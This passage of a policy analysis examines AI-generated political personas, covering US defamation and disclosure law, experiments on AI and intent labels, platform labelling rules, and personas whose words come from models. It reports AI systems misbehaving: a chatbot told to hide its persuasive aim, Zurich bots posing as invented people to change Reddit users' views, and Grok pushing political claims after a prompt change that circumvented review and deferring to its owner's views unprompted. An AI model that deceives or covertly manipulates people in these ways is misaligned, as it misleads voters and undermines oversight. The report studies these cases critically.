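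The candidate could also sue an unnamed defendant and ask the court to order the platform to reveal who runs the account. American courts do not grant such orders automatically, because the operator might be a citizen with a right to speak anonymously. In *Doe v. Cahill* (2005), which arose from anonymous attacks on a town councilman, the Delaware Supreme Court required the plaintiff to produce enough evidence to support the parts of the claim within the plaintiff's control. The candidate could probably do so, for example with the clinic's records. But the order might yield only a disposable email address and log-ins through a service that hides the user's location, and by then the election would be over.

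If investigators found the operator, the candidate would still have to prove actual malice. An invented accusation with no source would be strong evidence of malice, but an operator who had copied the accusation from another account could say that they believed it. Even if the candidate won, an American judgment might be impossible to collect in the operator's country.

The table shows why the other rules do not help, and which additional fact would make each one relevant.

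| Rule | Who could answer | Why it stops short of Dana | What would change that |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defamation law | the operator, and an owner or backer who approved the claim | nobody can name them | a name and proof that they knew or suspected the claim was false |
| Defamation law, with Section 230 | the platform | someone else made the video | evidence that the platform helped create it |
| FTC rules and New York's law | the operator or advertiser | the video sells nothing | an advert for a product, though only the advert would count |
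| FEC disclaimer rule | whoever paid for the message | nobody paid the platform | a fee to the platform for wider distribution |
| Ban on foreign spending | a foreign operator or backer | the video does not call for a vote | money spent on a message to defeat the candidate |
| California's AB 1130 | a person paid by a campaign committee, and the committee | it is an Ohio race with no known payment | a California race and proof of payment |
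| State laws on election deepfakes | mainly the maker or distributor | the invented person is Dana, not the candidate | fabricated footage of the candidate |

The gaps have different causes. Some laws, such as New York's, were never meant to cover politics. The FEC chose to leave videos like Dana's out of its disclaimer rule. Defamation law does cover this kind of harm, but the candidate cannot use it because the operator is hidden, so changing the definition of defamation would not help.

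The case would be easier if an American group had paid the operator. The group would have a bank account, staff and an address in the United States. The candidate could sue it without finding the operator, if there were evidence that the group had approved the accusation.

If the same video had concerned an election in the EU, it would have needed a label naming its sponsor if it was paid for, and the platform would have risked liability by ignoring a well-founded complaint. But the hidden operator could have ignored the EU's labelling rules as easily as any American ones.

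### Anonymous speakers and hidden payers

One remedy, requiring everyone who runs a political account to publish their name, resembles a rule the US Supreme Court rejected in *McIntyre v. Ohio Elections Commission* (1995). Ohio had fined Margaret McIntyre $100 for leaving her name off some leaflets she handed out against a school tax, which were signed only "Concerned Parents and Tax Payers". The Court struck down the law as applied to her. Authors may fear retaliation or want readers to consider an argument without prejudice, and anonymous writing has a long history in American politics. Alexander Hamilton, James Madison and John Jay, for example, published the *Federalist* essays as "Publius".

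A persona can protect the people behind it. After Venezuela's disputed election in 2024, journalists used two AI-generated presenters, "El Pana" and "La Chama", to read the news because the government was arresting reporters. A rule that forced the people behind every synthetic presenter to identify themselves would have exposed those journalists. VTubers also have ordinary reasons to keep their names private, such as avoiding stalkers.

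None of this requires secrecy about who is paying. McIntyre wrote and paid for her own leaflets, so her anonymity did not hide a sponsor. When a campaign secretly pays an operator to praise its candidate, it hides a payment that would affect how much weight voters give the praise. In *Citizens United v. FEC* (2010), the Supreme Court let companies spend freely on election messages, but eight of the nine justices upheld the requirement to disclose who was behind them. A rule could similarly let Dana's operator stay anonymous but require the post to name the backer.

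The distinction has weak points. Payers can face retaliation too, and the Supreme Court has exempted small parties from disclosure where their supporters risked harassment. Small creators may also struggle with the rules. Dustin Torreverde, a Californian creator who has never taken campaign money, told Austin that fines and lawyers' bills would be very hard on people like him. Exempting small payments from labelling would ease that problem, but a backer could then split its money among many small accounts, including as many synthetic personas as it chose to create.

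The argument for anonymity is also weaker for an invented biography than for a missing name. Readers of an unsigned leaflet know that the author is unknown and can discount what it says. Dana's followers think they know the author, and they believe the accusation partly because a nurse seems to be making it. *McIntyre* protects a speaker's right to withhold a name, and a right to supply false credentials would go further. *Alvarez* gives that broader claim some support, however, because the Court ruled for a man convicted of lying about winning a military medal.

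A rule requiring personas to name their sponsors would also have no effect on a persona without one. Emily Hart's operator had no known backer, so even a perfectly enforced sponsor rule would have left his political captions unchanged. Only an identity disclosure would have told his followers that the nurse from Buffalo was invented.

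## What labels and disclosures achieve

Besides identity and sponsors, an operator could disclose intent, meaning what the speaker is trying to make people believe or do. If Emily Hart's operator had done this, her followers would have known that the posts were meant to attract Trump supporters who might buy T-shirts and subscriptions.

All three kinds of disclosure could make people harder to persuade by adding to their persuasion knowledge. People who realise that someone is trying to change their mind tend to look for flaws in the argument. They may also resist simply because they feel their freedom to hold their own opinion is threatened, which psychologists call reactance. An intent disclosure gives people this knowledge directly. A sponsor disclosure leaves them to work out the motive from a name, which is easy for a candidate's campaign and hard for a group with a bland name. An identity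 disclosure helps least, because people can know that a face is computer-generated without knowing why someone made it.

However, an identity disclosure could also weaken a message if the account's authority comes from a life story, because followers who learn that nobody lived that life lose a reason to believe the account.

### A chatbot with its instructions on show

Rauchfleisch and Jungherr (2026), in *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots*, compared identity and intent disclosure directly. In the last week of July 2026, just before the EU's disclosure duty for chatbots took effect, they asked 1,500 adults in the United Kingdom how far they supported one of 60 policies, on a scale from 0 to 100. Each person then exchanged two to six rounds of messages with a chatbot that argued for the policy on behalf of a campaign, and rated the policy again. The chatbot relied on facts and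 evidence, and its instructions told it to hide its aim. Chance decided what people saw alongside it:

- nothing;
- a card before the conversation and a banner during it, both stating that the chatbot was AI;
- the same card and banner, plus the position the chatbot would argue for and its instructions word for word, including the order to hide its aim.

Support rose by 12.6 points with no disclosure, 13.1 points with the AI label and 6.3 points when people also saw the chatbot's aim and instructions.

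The label group moved half a point further because its members started out 1.7 points less favourable, and people who start lower tend to move further. After the researchers adjusted for this, the label's effect was 0.06 points, with a 90 percent confidence interval from −2.0 to 2.1. An equivalence test ruled out any effect larger than 3.7 points, which is good evidence that the label had almost no effect.

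People who saw the chatbot's instructions were more aware that it was trying to persuade them, found it more manipulative and argued back more, but were not noticeably angrier. About 15 percent of them wrote something like "I disagree" or "not convinced", compared with 7 percent in the other groups. These reactions fit the theory of persuasion knowledge. However, the researchers measured them after the change in opinion, so they cannot show that the reactions caused it. People who saw the instructions also judged the campaign's methods less acceptable and favoured stronger penalties for it. A campaign therefore has good reason not to disclose its intent voluntarily.

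The researchers note several limits to the result. Between 98 and 99 percent of people in every group knew they had talked to a chatbot, and 29.5 percent of those who saw no label remembered seeing one. The label gave them almost no new information, so the experiment does not show what labels do in a feed, where people may not know who or what made a post. The experiment also used policies on which chatbots had already proved persuasive, and the effect of an intent disclosure might fade as people got used to it.

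The intent disclosure combined several pieces of information, and the most damaging may have been that there was an order to hide the aim. An operator who declared an aim would have no such order to reveal, so an ordinary label such as "this account supports the Republicans" might have less effect.

The halving also applies only to people who have a persuasive conversation. In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) gave 3,160 American voters a general-purpose assistant. For some of them, it quietly argued against their view of universal basic income whenever the subject came up naturally. After eight weeks it had moved opinions by 0.034 standard deviations, compared with 0.36 for a single openly persuasive conversation. The subject never came up for 40 percent of the people with the stealth assistant. A persona's operator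 can raise a subject more easily, because a post can be about anything.

### Labels on arguments and pictures

An AI label can tell people something they didn't know without changing how much a message persuades them. In *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects*, Gallegos, Shani and colleagues (2025) showed 1,601 Americans a message supporting one of four little-discussed policies, such as importing medicines or letting colleges pay student athletes. OpenAI's GPT-4o wrote every message. The researchers told some readers that it came from an expert AI model, others that it came from a human policy expert, and the rest nothing.

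The messages raised support by an average of 9.74 points out of 100. Readers who saw the AI label moved only 0.11 points more than those who saw no label, with a confidence interval from −1.73 to 1.96. Without a label, 31 percent of readers thought an AI had written the message, 39 percent thought a human had, and the rest were unsure. The label must therefore have corrected or settled most readers' beliefs about who wrote the message.

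Gallegos and colleagues suggest that the style of the messages explains this. The messages used logic and evidence, which readers can weigh without caring who wrote them. Gallegos and colleagues expect a larger penalty for AI messages that sound more personal, and a persona's posts usually do. Older readers, however, moved about 3 points less with the AI label than with the human one.

Labels seem to affect judgments of accuracy more than opinions about policy. *AI labeling reduces the perceived accuracy of online content* (2025) describes an experiment in which a random sample of British adults rated an article as less accurate when it carried an AI label. The label had few other effects.

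Pictures are a better test of labels because a picture can be the evidence for a claim. *Labeling AI-generated media online* (Wittenberg, Epstein and colleagues, 2025) reports two experiments in which 7,579 Americans saw social media posts with misleading AI images, some of them political. In the first, an "AI-generated" label lowered belief in the post's claim by 0.14 standard deviations. In the second, a label that also warned that the image could be misleading lowered belief by 0.34 standard deviations. The plain AI label barely changed how willing people were to like or share the post.

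These posts showed events that had not happened, so learning that AI made the image removed most of the reason to believe the claim. Hart's caption calling for deportations did not rely on her picture as evidence, so a label would have discredited her without refuting her opinion.

### Labels on characters

*The Impact of Realism and AI Disclosure on Virtual Influencer Effectiveness* describes the largest test with virtual influencers, a field experiment that measured what more than 1.8 million consumers clicked on. More human-like characters drew more engagement. Disclosing that a character was AI reduced link clicks and three-second video plays, especially when the character was highly realistic.

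A follow-up online experiment suggested that disclosure violated people's expectations and caused negative feelings. The pattern reversed among people who had experience with virtual influencers, with realistic characters that carried a disclosure drawing more engagement than less human-like ones. Someone who already follows Miquela presumably expects such characters to be artificial and does not feel tricked.

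Clicks don't measure opinions, but they matter for persuasion because a video cannot influence someone who scrolls past it. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr's experiment could not detect this effect because participants had to complete at least two rounds of conversation. A label in a feed might reduce a persona's influence mainly by shrinking its audience.

Disclosure might also weaken the bond with viewers who stay. Carney, Riveros and Tully (2025) analysed engagement on TikTok after it introduced AI disclosures, and ran six experiments. Disclosures reduced engagement mainly because viewers thought the creator had made less effort and felt less of a parasocial connection. The drop was smaller when there were signs of effort. By contrast, *AI-Generated Algorithmic Virality* (2025), an audit by the research group AI Forensics, found no significant difference in engagement between labelled and unlabelled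 AI posts on TikTok. This evidence is weaker because creators had chosen which posts to label.

Sponsor disclosure has had less consistent effects. In two experiments in *Novelty vs. trust in virtual influencers*, human-like characters earned more trust than anime-like ones, and with it more engagement and interest in buying, but only when the sponsorship was not disclosed. A study summarised by the Advertising Research Foundation, which combined an experiment with an analysis of 48,000 Instagram comments, found that when a virtual influencer disclosed a sponsor, positive sentiment could rise while engagement fell. Both studies concerned advertising, so people might react differently when the disclosed sponsor is a political campaign.

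### When a label matters

These results are consistent with each other if a label works only when it tells people something new and the message depended on their not knowing it.

| Experiment | What the disclosure revealed | Was it news? | Did the message depend on hiding it? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rauchfleisch and Jungherr, AI label | the speaker was a chatbot | hardly | no | no change in persuasion |
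| Rauchfleisch and Jungherr, intent | its aim and instructions | largely | yes | persuasion halved |
| Gallegos and colleagues | AI wrote the message | for most readers | no, the case rested on evidence | no change in persuasion |
| Wittenberg and colleagues | AI made the image | for some viewers | yes, the image was the evidence | belief fell modestly |
| Field experiment with 1.8 million consumers | the influencer was AI | mainly for people new to such characters | probably in part | fewer clicks and video plays |

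A photorealistic persona that passes for human meets both conditions when it argues from its own life. Followers of Dana, the invented Ohio nurse, would learn from a label that no nurse had seen the clinic. A label on Miquela would change little, since most of her followers already know she is virtual. If a persona recites sound statistics, a label might not make them less convincing.

People also judge campaigns by who delivers the message. Jungherr and Rauchfleisch asked 1,800 people in each of the United States and the United Kingdom to evaluate planned outreach on an issue they cared about. The descriptions varied in whether a human or an AI chatbot would make contact and whether the aim was to inform or persuade. In both countries, people considered AI outreach less acceptable and more threatening to their autonomy, and thought less of the organisation behind it. They reacted similarly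 to openly persuasive outreach. In the later chatbot experiment, the AI label did not hurt the campaign's image, probably because everyone already knew they were talking to a chatbot.

Most of these experiments had political content, but none tested a persona with a political following. The chatbot argued for policies without a face or a life story, the written messages had no character presenting them, and the images illustrated single posts by strangers. The field experiment used virtual influencers but measured engagement among consumers. The climate studies by Fanjue Liu and Leping You came closer but did not measure whether opinions changed. The claim that labels would reduce the political influence of personas like Hart is therefore an inference.

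A label may also fail to fully undo an impression. Clark and Lewandowsky's *The Continued Influence of AI-Generated Deepfake Videos Despite Transparency Warnings* found that warnings did not stop fake videos from influencing viewers. PsyPost's *Deepfake videos degrade political reputations* reports that fact-checks made people less likely to believe fabricated footage of politicians but did not repair the politicians' reputations, although the ill feeling had largely faded by the end of the week. Both concern deepfakes of real people, but a false accusation by Dana ten days before a vote could do similar damage to its target, even if viewers knew that Dana was invented.

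### What the platforms require

Instagram, TikTok and YouTube all require some creators to label AI content, and they also add labels automatically. Rijsbosch, Bekavac and colleagues (2026) compared the platforms' rules in August 2026 for *Drowning in AI Slop*. On 21 September they uploaded photorealistic pictures and videos from ten AI tools, all showing a person walking down a street, to see which ones the platforms would label automatically.

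| Platform | What creators must label | What triggers an automatic label | Test files labelled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instagram | photorealistic video and realistic audio, but not images | Meta's own AI tools; standard signals in the file | 14 of 17 |
| TikTok | AI-generated or heavily edited content showing realistic scenes or people | TikTok's AI effects; Content Credentials | 10 of 17 |
| YouTube | photorealistic content that AI generated or meaningfully altered | YouTube's AI tools; Content Credentials; an internal detection system | 5 of 8 |

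X also labels some content automatically, but does not require creators to do so.

Content Credentials are signed records attached to a file that show which tools made or edited it. They work only if the AI tool adds them, nobody removes them and the platform reads them. TikTok labelled neither the image nor the video from OpenAI's tools, although both files carried credentials. When Rijsbosch and colleagues downloaded their posts, most of the original signals had gone. Someone who saves a video from one platform and posts it on another may therefore upload a file with no signals left.

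Platforms seem to be getting better at detecting AI content. In 2025, Indicator, a publication that investigates online deception, uploaded 516 AI posts to five platforms and found correct labels on 169. In March 2026, YouTube labelled about half of a new batch, TikTok about a third and Instagram 15 of 105 images, according to Indicator's *AI labeling is still very much a work in progress*. The later test used different tools and far fewer files, so the size of the improvement is uncertain.

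Platforms also catch controlled uploads more easily than ordinary posts. Rijsbosch and colleagues collected 10,722 public posts and checked a random 500 by hand. They identified 43 deepfakes on subjects such as war and elections, of which only 14 (33 percent) had a platform label. Their definition of a deepfake included realistic people who could plausibly exist, so it would cover many personas. TikTok says it has labelled more than 3 billion videos (ChannelX, 2026), but without the total number of AI videos, this figure does not show how many it misses.

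Labels on individual posts are a poor way to disclose that a persona is artificial. A viewer who sees an "AI info" tag on a photo might think someone had edited the background. Some tags are also hard to find. According to Meta's help page, if AI only modified a post, the information appears in a menu rather than on the post.

Instagram's label for whole accounts began as a voluntary "AI creator" label for people who mainly post AI content, according to MediaPost's *Instagram Unveils New 'AI Creator' Account Label*. On 31 August 2026, Instagram renamed it "AI-generated profile" and announced that it would recommend accounts less if they featured an AI-generated person without the label, according to TechRepublic's *Instagram Cracks Down on AI Influencers That Pretend to Be Real* (2026). Net Influencer's *Instagram to Limit the Reach of Unlabeled AI-Generated Profiles* reports that creators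 who apply the label themselves keep their normal reach. Creators caught without the label can add it or appeal, and real people who use AI tools do not need it, according to Outlook Business' *Instagram’s New AI Rule*.

The new label shows whether the person exists, which is the right thing to disclose about a persona. But it appears beside a post only if the post doesn't already have an AI label, so some viewers may see only the vaguer AI label unless they open the profile. The new label also doesn't disclose who operates or backs the persona, or for what purpose.

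### Why the avatars had no labels

The 304 pro-Trump accounts on TikTok showed realistic people, so TikTok's labeling rule applied to them. Researchers told The New York Times, in the article republished by The Star, that the comments suggested many viewers took the avatars for real people. An operator who wanted viewers to believe that had a reason not to add a label.

TikTok's automatic system should have labelled the posts when the operators did not. Nobody has published which tools the operators used, so it is unclear why the system failed. The tools may not have attached Content Credentials, editing may have removed them, or TikTok may have missed them, as it did with OpenAI's files. The same faces appeared on several accounts, and the credentials could have been lost each time a post was copied. TikTok was also unlikely to catch everything at the time, since it labelled only about a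 third of Indicator's uploads that March.

Instagram banned both Hart and Jessica Foster before it announced the reach penalty. Its labeling requirement, as worded in August, would not have covered their still pictures. Meta told the Times that AI-generated content could be hard to identify.

TikTok announced in July 2026 that it would test better ways to detect accounts devoted to AI spam about politics, finance and medicine, according to Search Engine Journal's *TikTok Targets AI-Generated Spam Accounts In High-Risk Topics*. Checking whole accounts makes sense for a network like this one, because the accounts still share scripts and faces even if someone has stripped every signal from the files.

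### When only honest operators label

If honest operators label their personas and dishonest ones do not, the labels mostly go to the characters that deceive people least. Labels may also mislead viewers about unlabelled personas. Mitrevska, Donat and colleagues (2026) note in *EEG and Eye-Tracking Evidence That AI Disclosure Shapes Face Evaluation* that people can no longer reliably tell AI-generated portraits from photographs, so a label may be their only clue. They also describe the "implied truth effect", in which warnings on some items make the unmarked ones more credible, even after researchers explain the labelling policy to participants.

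Suppose a feed contains 100 accounts that look like ordinary voters, of which 88 are real and 12 are AI personas. Before any labelling, a viewer who picks one at random has an 88 percent chance of finding a real person. If the platform labels a third of the personas, four drop out of the unlabelled group, and the chance becomes:

88 ÷ 96 ≈ 92 percent

The viewer should trust unlabelled accounts slightly more than before. But a viewer who assumes that the platform labels every persona will completely trust every unlabelled account, including the eight hidden personas.

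An experiment reviewed in *Unspectacular Feed* (2026) found a similar over-reliance. Labels reduced belief in false claims illustrated with AI images, but people became more receptive to false claims with human-made images and more sceptical of true claims with labelled AI images. A health charity that labels its virtual influencer could therefore lose some credibility, while an unlabelled persona spreading a false rumour could gain some.

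Disclosing AI use can reduce trust in an operator as well as clicks. The same review cites 13 experiments by Schilke and Reimann in which people trusted others less after they disclosed using AI, whether the disclosure was voluntary or compulsory. In Copenhagen Business School's *AI labels reduce social media engagement*, a researcher warns that AI can weaken content that relies on authenticity or emotional value. Virtual influencers rely heavily on both. YouTube does not reduce recommendations or advertising income for labelled videos, according to The Next Web's *YouTube will now automatically label AI-generated videos*, but viewers may still scroll past them.

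Instagram's rule tries to make hiding cost more than labelling. Whether it succeeds depends on how often Instagram catches unlabelled personas. Suppose a label costs an operator 20 percent of a persona's views, and losing recommendations costs 60 percent. Hiding then pays whenever the chance of detection is below:

20 ÷ 60 ≈ 33 percent

These costs are invented, and nobody has published Instagram's detection rate for such accounts. A studio with a reputation to protect would lose more than this sum if it were caught, and an operator of hundreds of cheap avatars would lose less.

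## Personas whose words come from an AI model

Instagram's "AI-generated profile" label would look the same on Emily Hart, whose captions a student wrote himself, and on a character whose every sentence comes from a language model. Followers could not tell from the label whether anyone had read the text before it was posted, which matters if the text accuses a candidate of a crime.

### How much the model decides

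Operators can hand over the work by degrees.

| What the model does | Case | Known human editing |
|---|---|---|
| Draws the pictures while a person writes | Emily Hart, early 2026 | the student says he wrote every caption |
| Drafts posts that a person approves | Truth Terminal, from June 2024 | its creator says he chooses among the drafts |
| Writes and publishes under standing instructions | Neuro-sama, from December 2022; Grok's replies on X in 2025 | instructions and filters beforehand, deletion afterwards |
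| Also chooses its own aims | no documented case | |

Jessica Foster had a million followers, but nobody has established whether a person or a model wrote her captions. Operators' own claims can also be unreliable. On 7 September 2026 the streamer N3on, a real person, announced a never-ending stream by an AI version of himself. Later that day he answered critics by telling viewers "it's not AI" (Ocho, 2026, *N3on Launches 24/7 AI-Generated Stream of Himself*), so it is unclear what they had been watching.

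### Choosing among the drafts

Andy Ayrey, a performance artist and researcher from New Zealand, created Truth Terminal, an X account that mixes obscene jokes with musings on forests, memes and the future of AI. It had nearly 250,000 followers by October 2025 (Walker, 2025, *An AI became a crypto millionaire*). The investors Ben Horowitz and Marc Andreessen promoted it as "an autonomous chatbot" in the notes to a podcast episode (Horowitz and Andreessen, 2024, *Truth Terminal*).

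Ayrey describes a less autonomous system. His software lets the model read its feed and write replies, but nothing goes out without his input. He told Walker that full autonomy would be easy but "irresponsible". If a draft might incite a riot, for example, he prompts the model for more drafts and tries to pick the one that best represents its intent. "I select branches", he said in the Collective Intelligence Project interview *Andy Ayrey on Truth Terminal, Agentic AI, and Data Commons*.

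Selecting gives an operator a great deal of control. Suppose that one draft in 20 praises a certain candidate. An operator who asks for 50 drafts has this chance of getting at least one that does:

1 − (19/20)⁵⁰ ≈ 0.92

Goffman defines the author as whoever selected the sentiments and the words, so the operator would be at least a co-author of that draft. The operator could still post it and truthfully say that the model wrote every word.

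Ayrey says he used repeated drafts for a different purpose in the decision that made the account famous, to check whether the model was consistent. On 10 October 2024 an anonymous account with few followers replied to a Truth Terminal post with a link to Goatseus Maximus (GOAT), a new memecoin, or joke cryptocurrency. Ayrey asked the model several times whether it endorsed or condemned the coin. Nearly all the drafts endorsed it, so he approved the post. A month later the coins in circulation were worth more than $1 billion, but their value later settled at around $80 million. Traders sent the project so many tokens that its holdings peaked at $50 million or $66 million (Walker gives both figures).

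The consistency suggests that Ayrey did not try to elicit an endorsement, although only he saw the drafts. Either way, a person read the post, knew it could move a market and published it.

Andreessen had given the project about $50,000 in bitcoin that July. Ayrey says that Andreessen first checked privately that the bot was truly autonomous. Protos' *Marc Andreessen gave an AI agent $50,000 of bitcoin* argues that Andreessen knew he was funding a person, and that both men played up the story. It also says that Ayrey can change the bot's code or shut it down at any time. According to the reporter Burt Helm, the account had only a few dozen followers before Andreessen followed it, so his attention may have been worth more than the bitcoin.

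Of these personas, Truth Terminal comes closest to choosing its own aims. Its website lists goals such as planting "a LOT of trees" and buying Andreessen. Its creator, Andy Ayrey, asks the model for its goals and tries to carry them out, but he decides which ones to act on. He is also setting up a non-profit to own the bot's wallets and intellectual property until the law lets AI systems own property.

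### No time to approve

The AI character Neuro-sama talks to viewers live on Twitch, so its replies can't wait for anyone's approval. In January 2026 its channel had more than 160,000 active subscriptions, the most on the platform and over twice as many as the leading human streamer, Jynxzi, according to Tubefilter (2026). But Spilled's *Vedal987 hits 162,000 active Twitch subscriptions* reports that about 158,000 of them were gifts that fans bought for other viewers, and that the channel had only about 7,500 subscriptions five days earlier. The record is therefore better evidence of a core of devoted fans with money to spend than of 160,000 people who each chose to pay.

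The developer, known as Vedal, has to control the model's words in advance, through its set-up and filters. In January 2023 Twitch suspended the channel for two weeks for hateful conduct. Twitch did not say which remarks were at fault, but the model had recently produced a reply doubting that the Holocaust happened, and Vedal said he was strengthening the filters. Viewers still hear any remark that the filter's designer did not anticipate and the filter cannot recognise.

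### Four sources of a persona's opinions

A persona's opinions can come from the model's training, its written instructions, its memory or its followers.

Training shapes a model before it writes anything for the persona. A provider trains the model on an enormous amount of text, and an operator can then fine-tune it, which means training it further on a smaller collection. Ayrey fine-tuned Meta's Llama on transcripts of his conversations with Anthropic's Claude Opus, which covered memes, past relationships and psychedelics. He told CIP that about 500 megabytes was enough for the model to absorb his outlook. An operator with a political aim could do the same with partisan articles, and there would be no instruction for anyone to find.

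Providers can also alter a model's internal workings. In 2024 Anthropic identified the parts of a Claude model that represented the Golden Gate Bridge and amplified them. When asked how to spend $10, the model recommended driving across the bridge and paying the toll, according to Platformer's *Great Replacement Grok and the age of adversarial AI*. A provider could in principle amplify a model's representation of a party or politician the same way.

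Written instructions are quicker to change. The operator writes a system prompt, which the software gives the model before each conversation, so a new sentence takes effect in the next one.

A language model does not by itself retain anything from one conversation to the next, so a persona's memory has to come from separate software. This software saves earlier posts, or summaries of them, and adds them to the model's input. If a persona mentions an invented brother who lost his job, the brother can reappear in a post a month later. A false accusation can also reappear if the operator deletes the original post but not the saved copy.

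Followers supply the remaining input. Whoever launched GOAT got an account with a large following to promote the coin by replying to that account. They behaved much like a backer, but had no contract and, according to Ayrey, no prior arrangement with him. A campaign worker could try the same with a persona that reads the replies it receives, and if no person approved the posts, the operator might never notice.

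### Grok in May and July 2025

Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's company xAI, replies in public when X users tag its account under a post. It is the best-documented case of new instructions changing what a widely followed AI account published about politics, though it has no life story and so is not a typical virtual influencer. xAI also owns X, so the same company owns and operates the account, provides its model and runs the platform.

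On 14 May 2025, Grok spent several hours answering questions about baseball salaries and a streaming service with remarks on "white genocide" in South Africa, an unfounded claim that Musk had promoted. The next day xAI announced that someone had made an "unauthorized modification" to the prompt at about 3:15 a.m. Pacific time, which "directed Grok to provide a specific response on a political topic". According to Bloomberg Law's *Musk's xAI Blames Rogue Tampering for 'White Genocide' Glitches* (2025), the company said that its review process for such changes "was circumvented". xAI did not name the person responsible. It promised stricter review, round-the-clock monitoring and public prompts, and it now has a page on the code-sharing site GitHub for the prompts of its chat assistant and its X bot.

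Over the weekend of 4 July, new lines appeared in Grok's published prompt, telling it to assume that "subjective viewpoints sourced from the media are biased" and not to avoid "politically incorrect" claims that were well substantiated. Users soon noticed a shift to the right. In one reply, Grok called electing more Democrats "detrimental" and cited the conservative Heritage Foundation, according to *Users accuse Elon Musk's Grok of a rightward tilt* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2025).

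On 8 July 2025, Grok's account praised Adolf Hitler and adopted the name "MechaHitler". xAI removed the "politically incorrect" line from Grok's instructions that day, according to NPR's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot, Grok, started calling itself 'MechaHitler'* (2025).

Four days later xAI apologised and, in an explanation reproduced by Willison (2025), blamed different lines that an update had made active for 16 hours. One line told Grok not to fear offending "people who are politically correct". The others told it to reflect the tone of the post it was answering and to reply "just like a human". xAI said that together these lines made Grok echo earlier posts in a thread, including hateful ones. Willison pointed out in *Grok 4 Heavy won't reveal its system prompt* that the line about offending people did not appear in the published history of Grok's prompts, which the company updated by hand.

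The explanation also appeared on Grok's own account, so readers saw antisemitic replies, automated apologies for them and the company's technical report under one name, with little to show which ones a person had written.

xAI kept adjusting. A new prompt on 11 July told Grok not to "blindly trust" the mainstream media, and on 15 July the company restored an earlier version that permitted "politically incorrect" answers, according to The Decoder's *New York Times says xAI systematically pushed Grok's answers*.

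New York Times reporters put 41 political questions to Grok under its successive prompts. By 11 July, more than half the answers had moved to the right, particularly on government and the economy, and about a third had moved to the left, mostly on social issues such as abortion, according to a passage quoted in FlowingData's *Grok chatbot reflects political bias and Elon Musk's preferences* (2025). A version for businesses that lacked the editorial instructions gave much more neutral answers.

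The test is good evidence that a few sentences of instructions can change an account's politics, because it varied little else. It also shows the limits of those instructions, since many answers moved the other way. The model's training probably explains some of that, and ordinary variation between answers may too. The reporters could test only the prompts they had, and at least one line in use was missing from the public record.

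Some changes to Grok closely followed Musk's complaints. WUSF (2025) reported that when Grok named "misinformation and disinformation" as the greatest threat to Western civilisation, Musk promised to "fix that by morning", and the answer became "low fertility rates". Nobody measured whether these changes affected readers' opinions.

### When the persona answers

A persona that answers each follower and remembers the exchange offers more than a parasocial relationship, which is one-sided by definition. This makes evidence from chatbot conversations relevant, including the British petition experiments. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr cite research in which such conversations changed attitudes for weeks, and other work in which AI models persuaded people at least as well as humans did. They also cite Boissin and colleagues (2025), who found that a conversation was about equally persuasive whether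 people thought they were talking to an AI or a person. If that holds for personas, passing as human may matter more for getting someone to start a conversation than for persuading them during it.

AI can also answer messages that a persona's operator has no time for. Emily Hart's account received 100 to 300 private messages a day, and the student who ran it ignored most of them. At two minutes each, answering them all would have taken him between three hours and 20 minutes and ten hours a day. A model could have replied while he was at medical school.

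Researchers at the University of Zurich secretly tested such replies on the Reddit forum r/changemyview, which caused an outcry when the experiment came to light in 2025. Users of the forum post an opinion and give a "delta" to any reply that changes it. The AI-written replies sometimes claimed invented identities, including that of a Black man who opposed Black Lives Matter. In an unpublished draft, the researchers reported that their bots earned deltas several times as often as human commenters. The posters had invited counterarguments, and a delta shows only that a user said their mind had changed. Still, the experiment is closer to a persona like Hart than the petition experiments are, because the bots sometimes used false life stories and the readers did not know they were in a study.

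Failures are also easier to catch when a persona's replies are public. People caught Grok's within hours because anyone could read the posts and copy them. If a persona made the same claims in private messages, each follower would see only their own conversation, and a candidate it accused might never find out.

Followers can also question the persona. In February 2025, X users asked Grok to show its reasoning about who spread the most misinformation. The answer revealed an instruction to ignore sources that named Musk or Donald Trump, according to *Why does Grok post false, offensive things on X?* (Czopek, 2025). An xAI engineer confirmed that an employee had made the change and said the company had reversed it. Without such confirmation, a model's account of its own instructions is weak evidence because the model may have invented it.

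### The responsibility gap

In *The responsibility gap* (2004), the philosopher Andreas Matthias argued that machines that learn would do things for which nobody could fairly be blamed. Manufacturers answer for ordinary machines because they can predict how those machines will behave. A machine that keeps learning in use breaks that link. Applied to a persona's false statement about a candidate, the argument runs:

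1. People are to blame for something only if they could foresee it and had enough control to prevent it.
2. Nobody wrote the statement, because a model produced it.
3. Nobody foresaw it, because it depended on training, memory and followers' messages in a combination that no person had examined.
4. The model is not to blame, because it is not the kind of thing that can deserve blame.
5. So nobody is to blame for the statement.

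A fault in Grok 4, released in July 2025, gives the argument some support. When the programmer Simon Willison asked the model which side it supported in the conflict between Israel and the Palestinians, it searched X for Elon Musk's posts on the subject before answering "Israel". Willison thought there was "a good chance this behavior is unintended", according to *New Grok AI model surprises experts by checking Elon Musk's views*. If Willison was right, the model deferred to its owner's views without being told to.

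The premise about foresight is the weakest, because people can be to blame for a risk without predicting exactly how it will turn out. Ayrey compares Truth Terminal to "a very poorly behaved dog", and an owner who drops the lead is at fault if the dog bites someone, even if they could not have known whom it would bite. N3on seems to have accepted something similar when, before going to bed, he asked viewers of his supposed AI stream not to make him do anything that could get him jailed.

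A model's unpredictability can even strengthen the case against its operator. Alex Mahadevan of the Poynter Institute told Czopek that "a single sentence can fundamentally change the way these systems respond". An operator who knows this has a reason to test each sentence before millions of people see the result. By July, xAI had already reversed two prompt changes that year, so it could have foreseen another failure of that kind.

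The operator also chose to deploy the persona, can stop it and often profits from it. The first two are forms of control, so they are relevant to blame, while profit is more relevant to who should pay. If a delivery company's van skids on ice through no fault of the driver, we might still expect the company to pay for the damage, since it earns money by putting vans on the road.

A defender of Matthias could answer that this makes the operator responsible for deploying the persona, not for the statement. An operator might test carefully, install good filters, monitor the account and still publish one false accusation in a million replies. Treating that operator like someone who wrote the accusation seems too harsh, but the gap in responsibility is small. It closes once the operator learns of the statement, because leaving it up is then a decision. The accused candidate also needs a correction,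 and perhaps compensation, whether or not anyone deserves blame. Compensation is harder to get under American law, because a candidate who sues for defamation must prove what the defendant knew.

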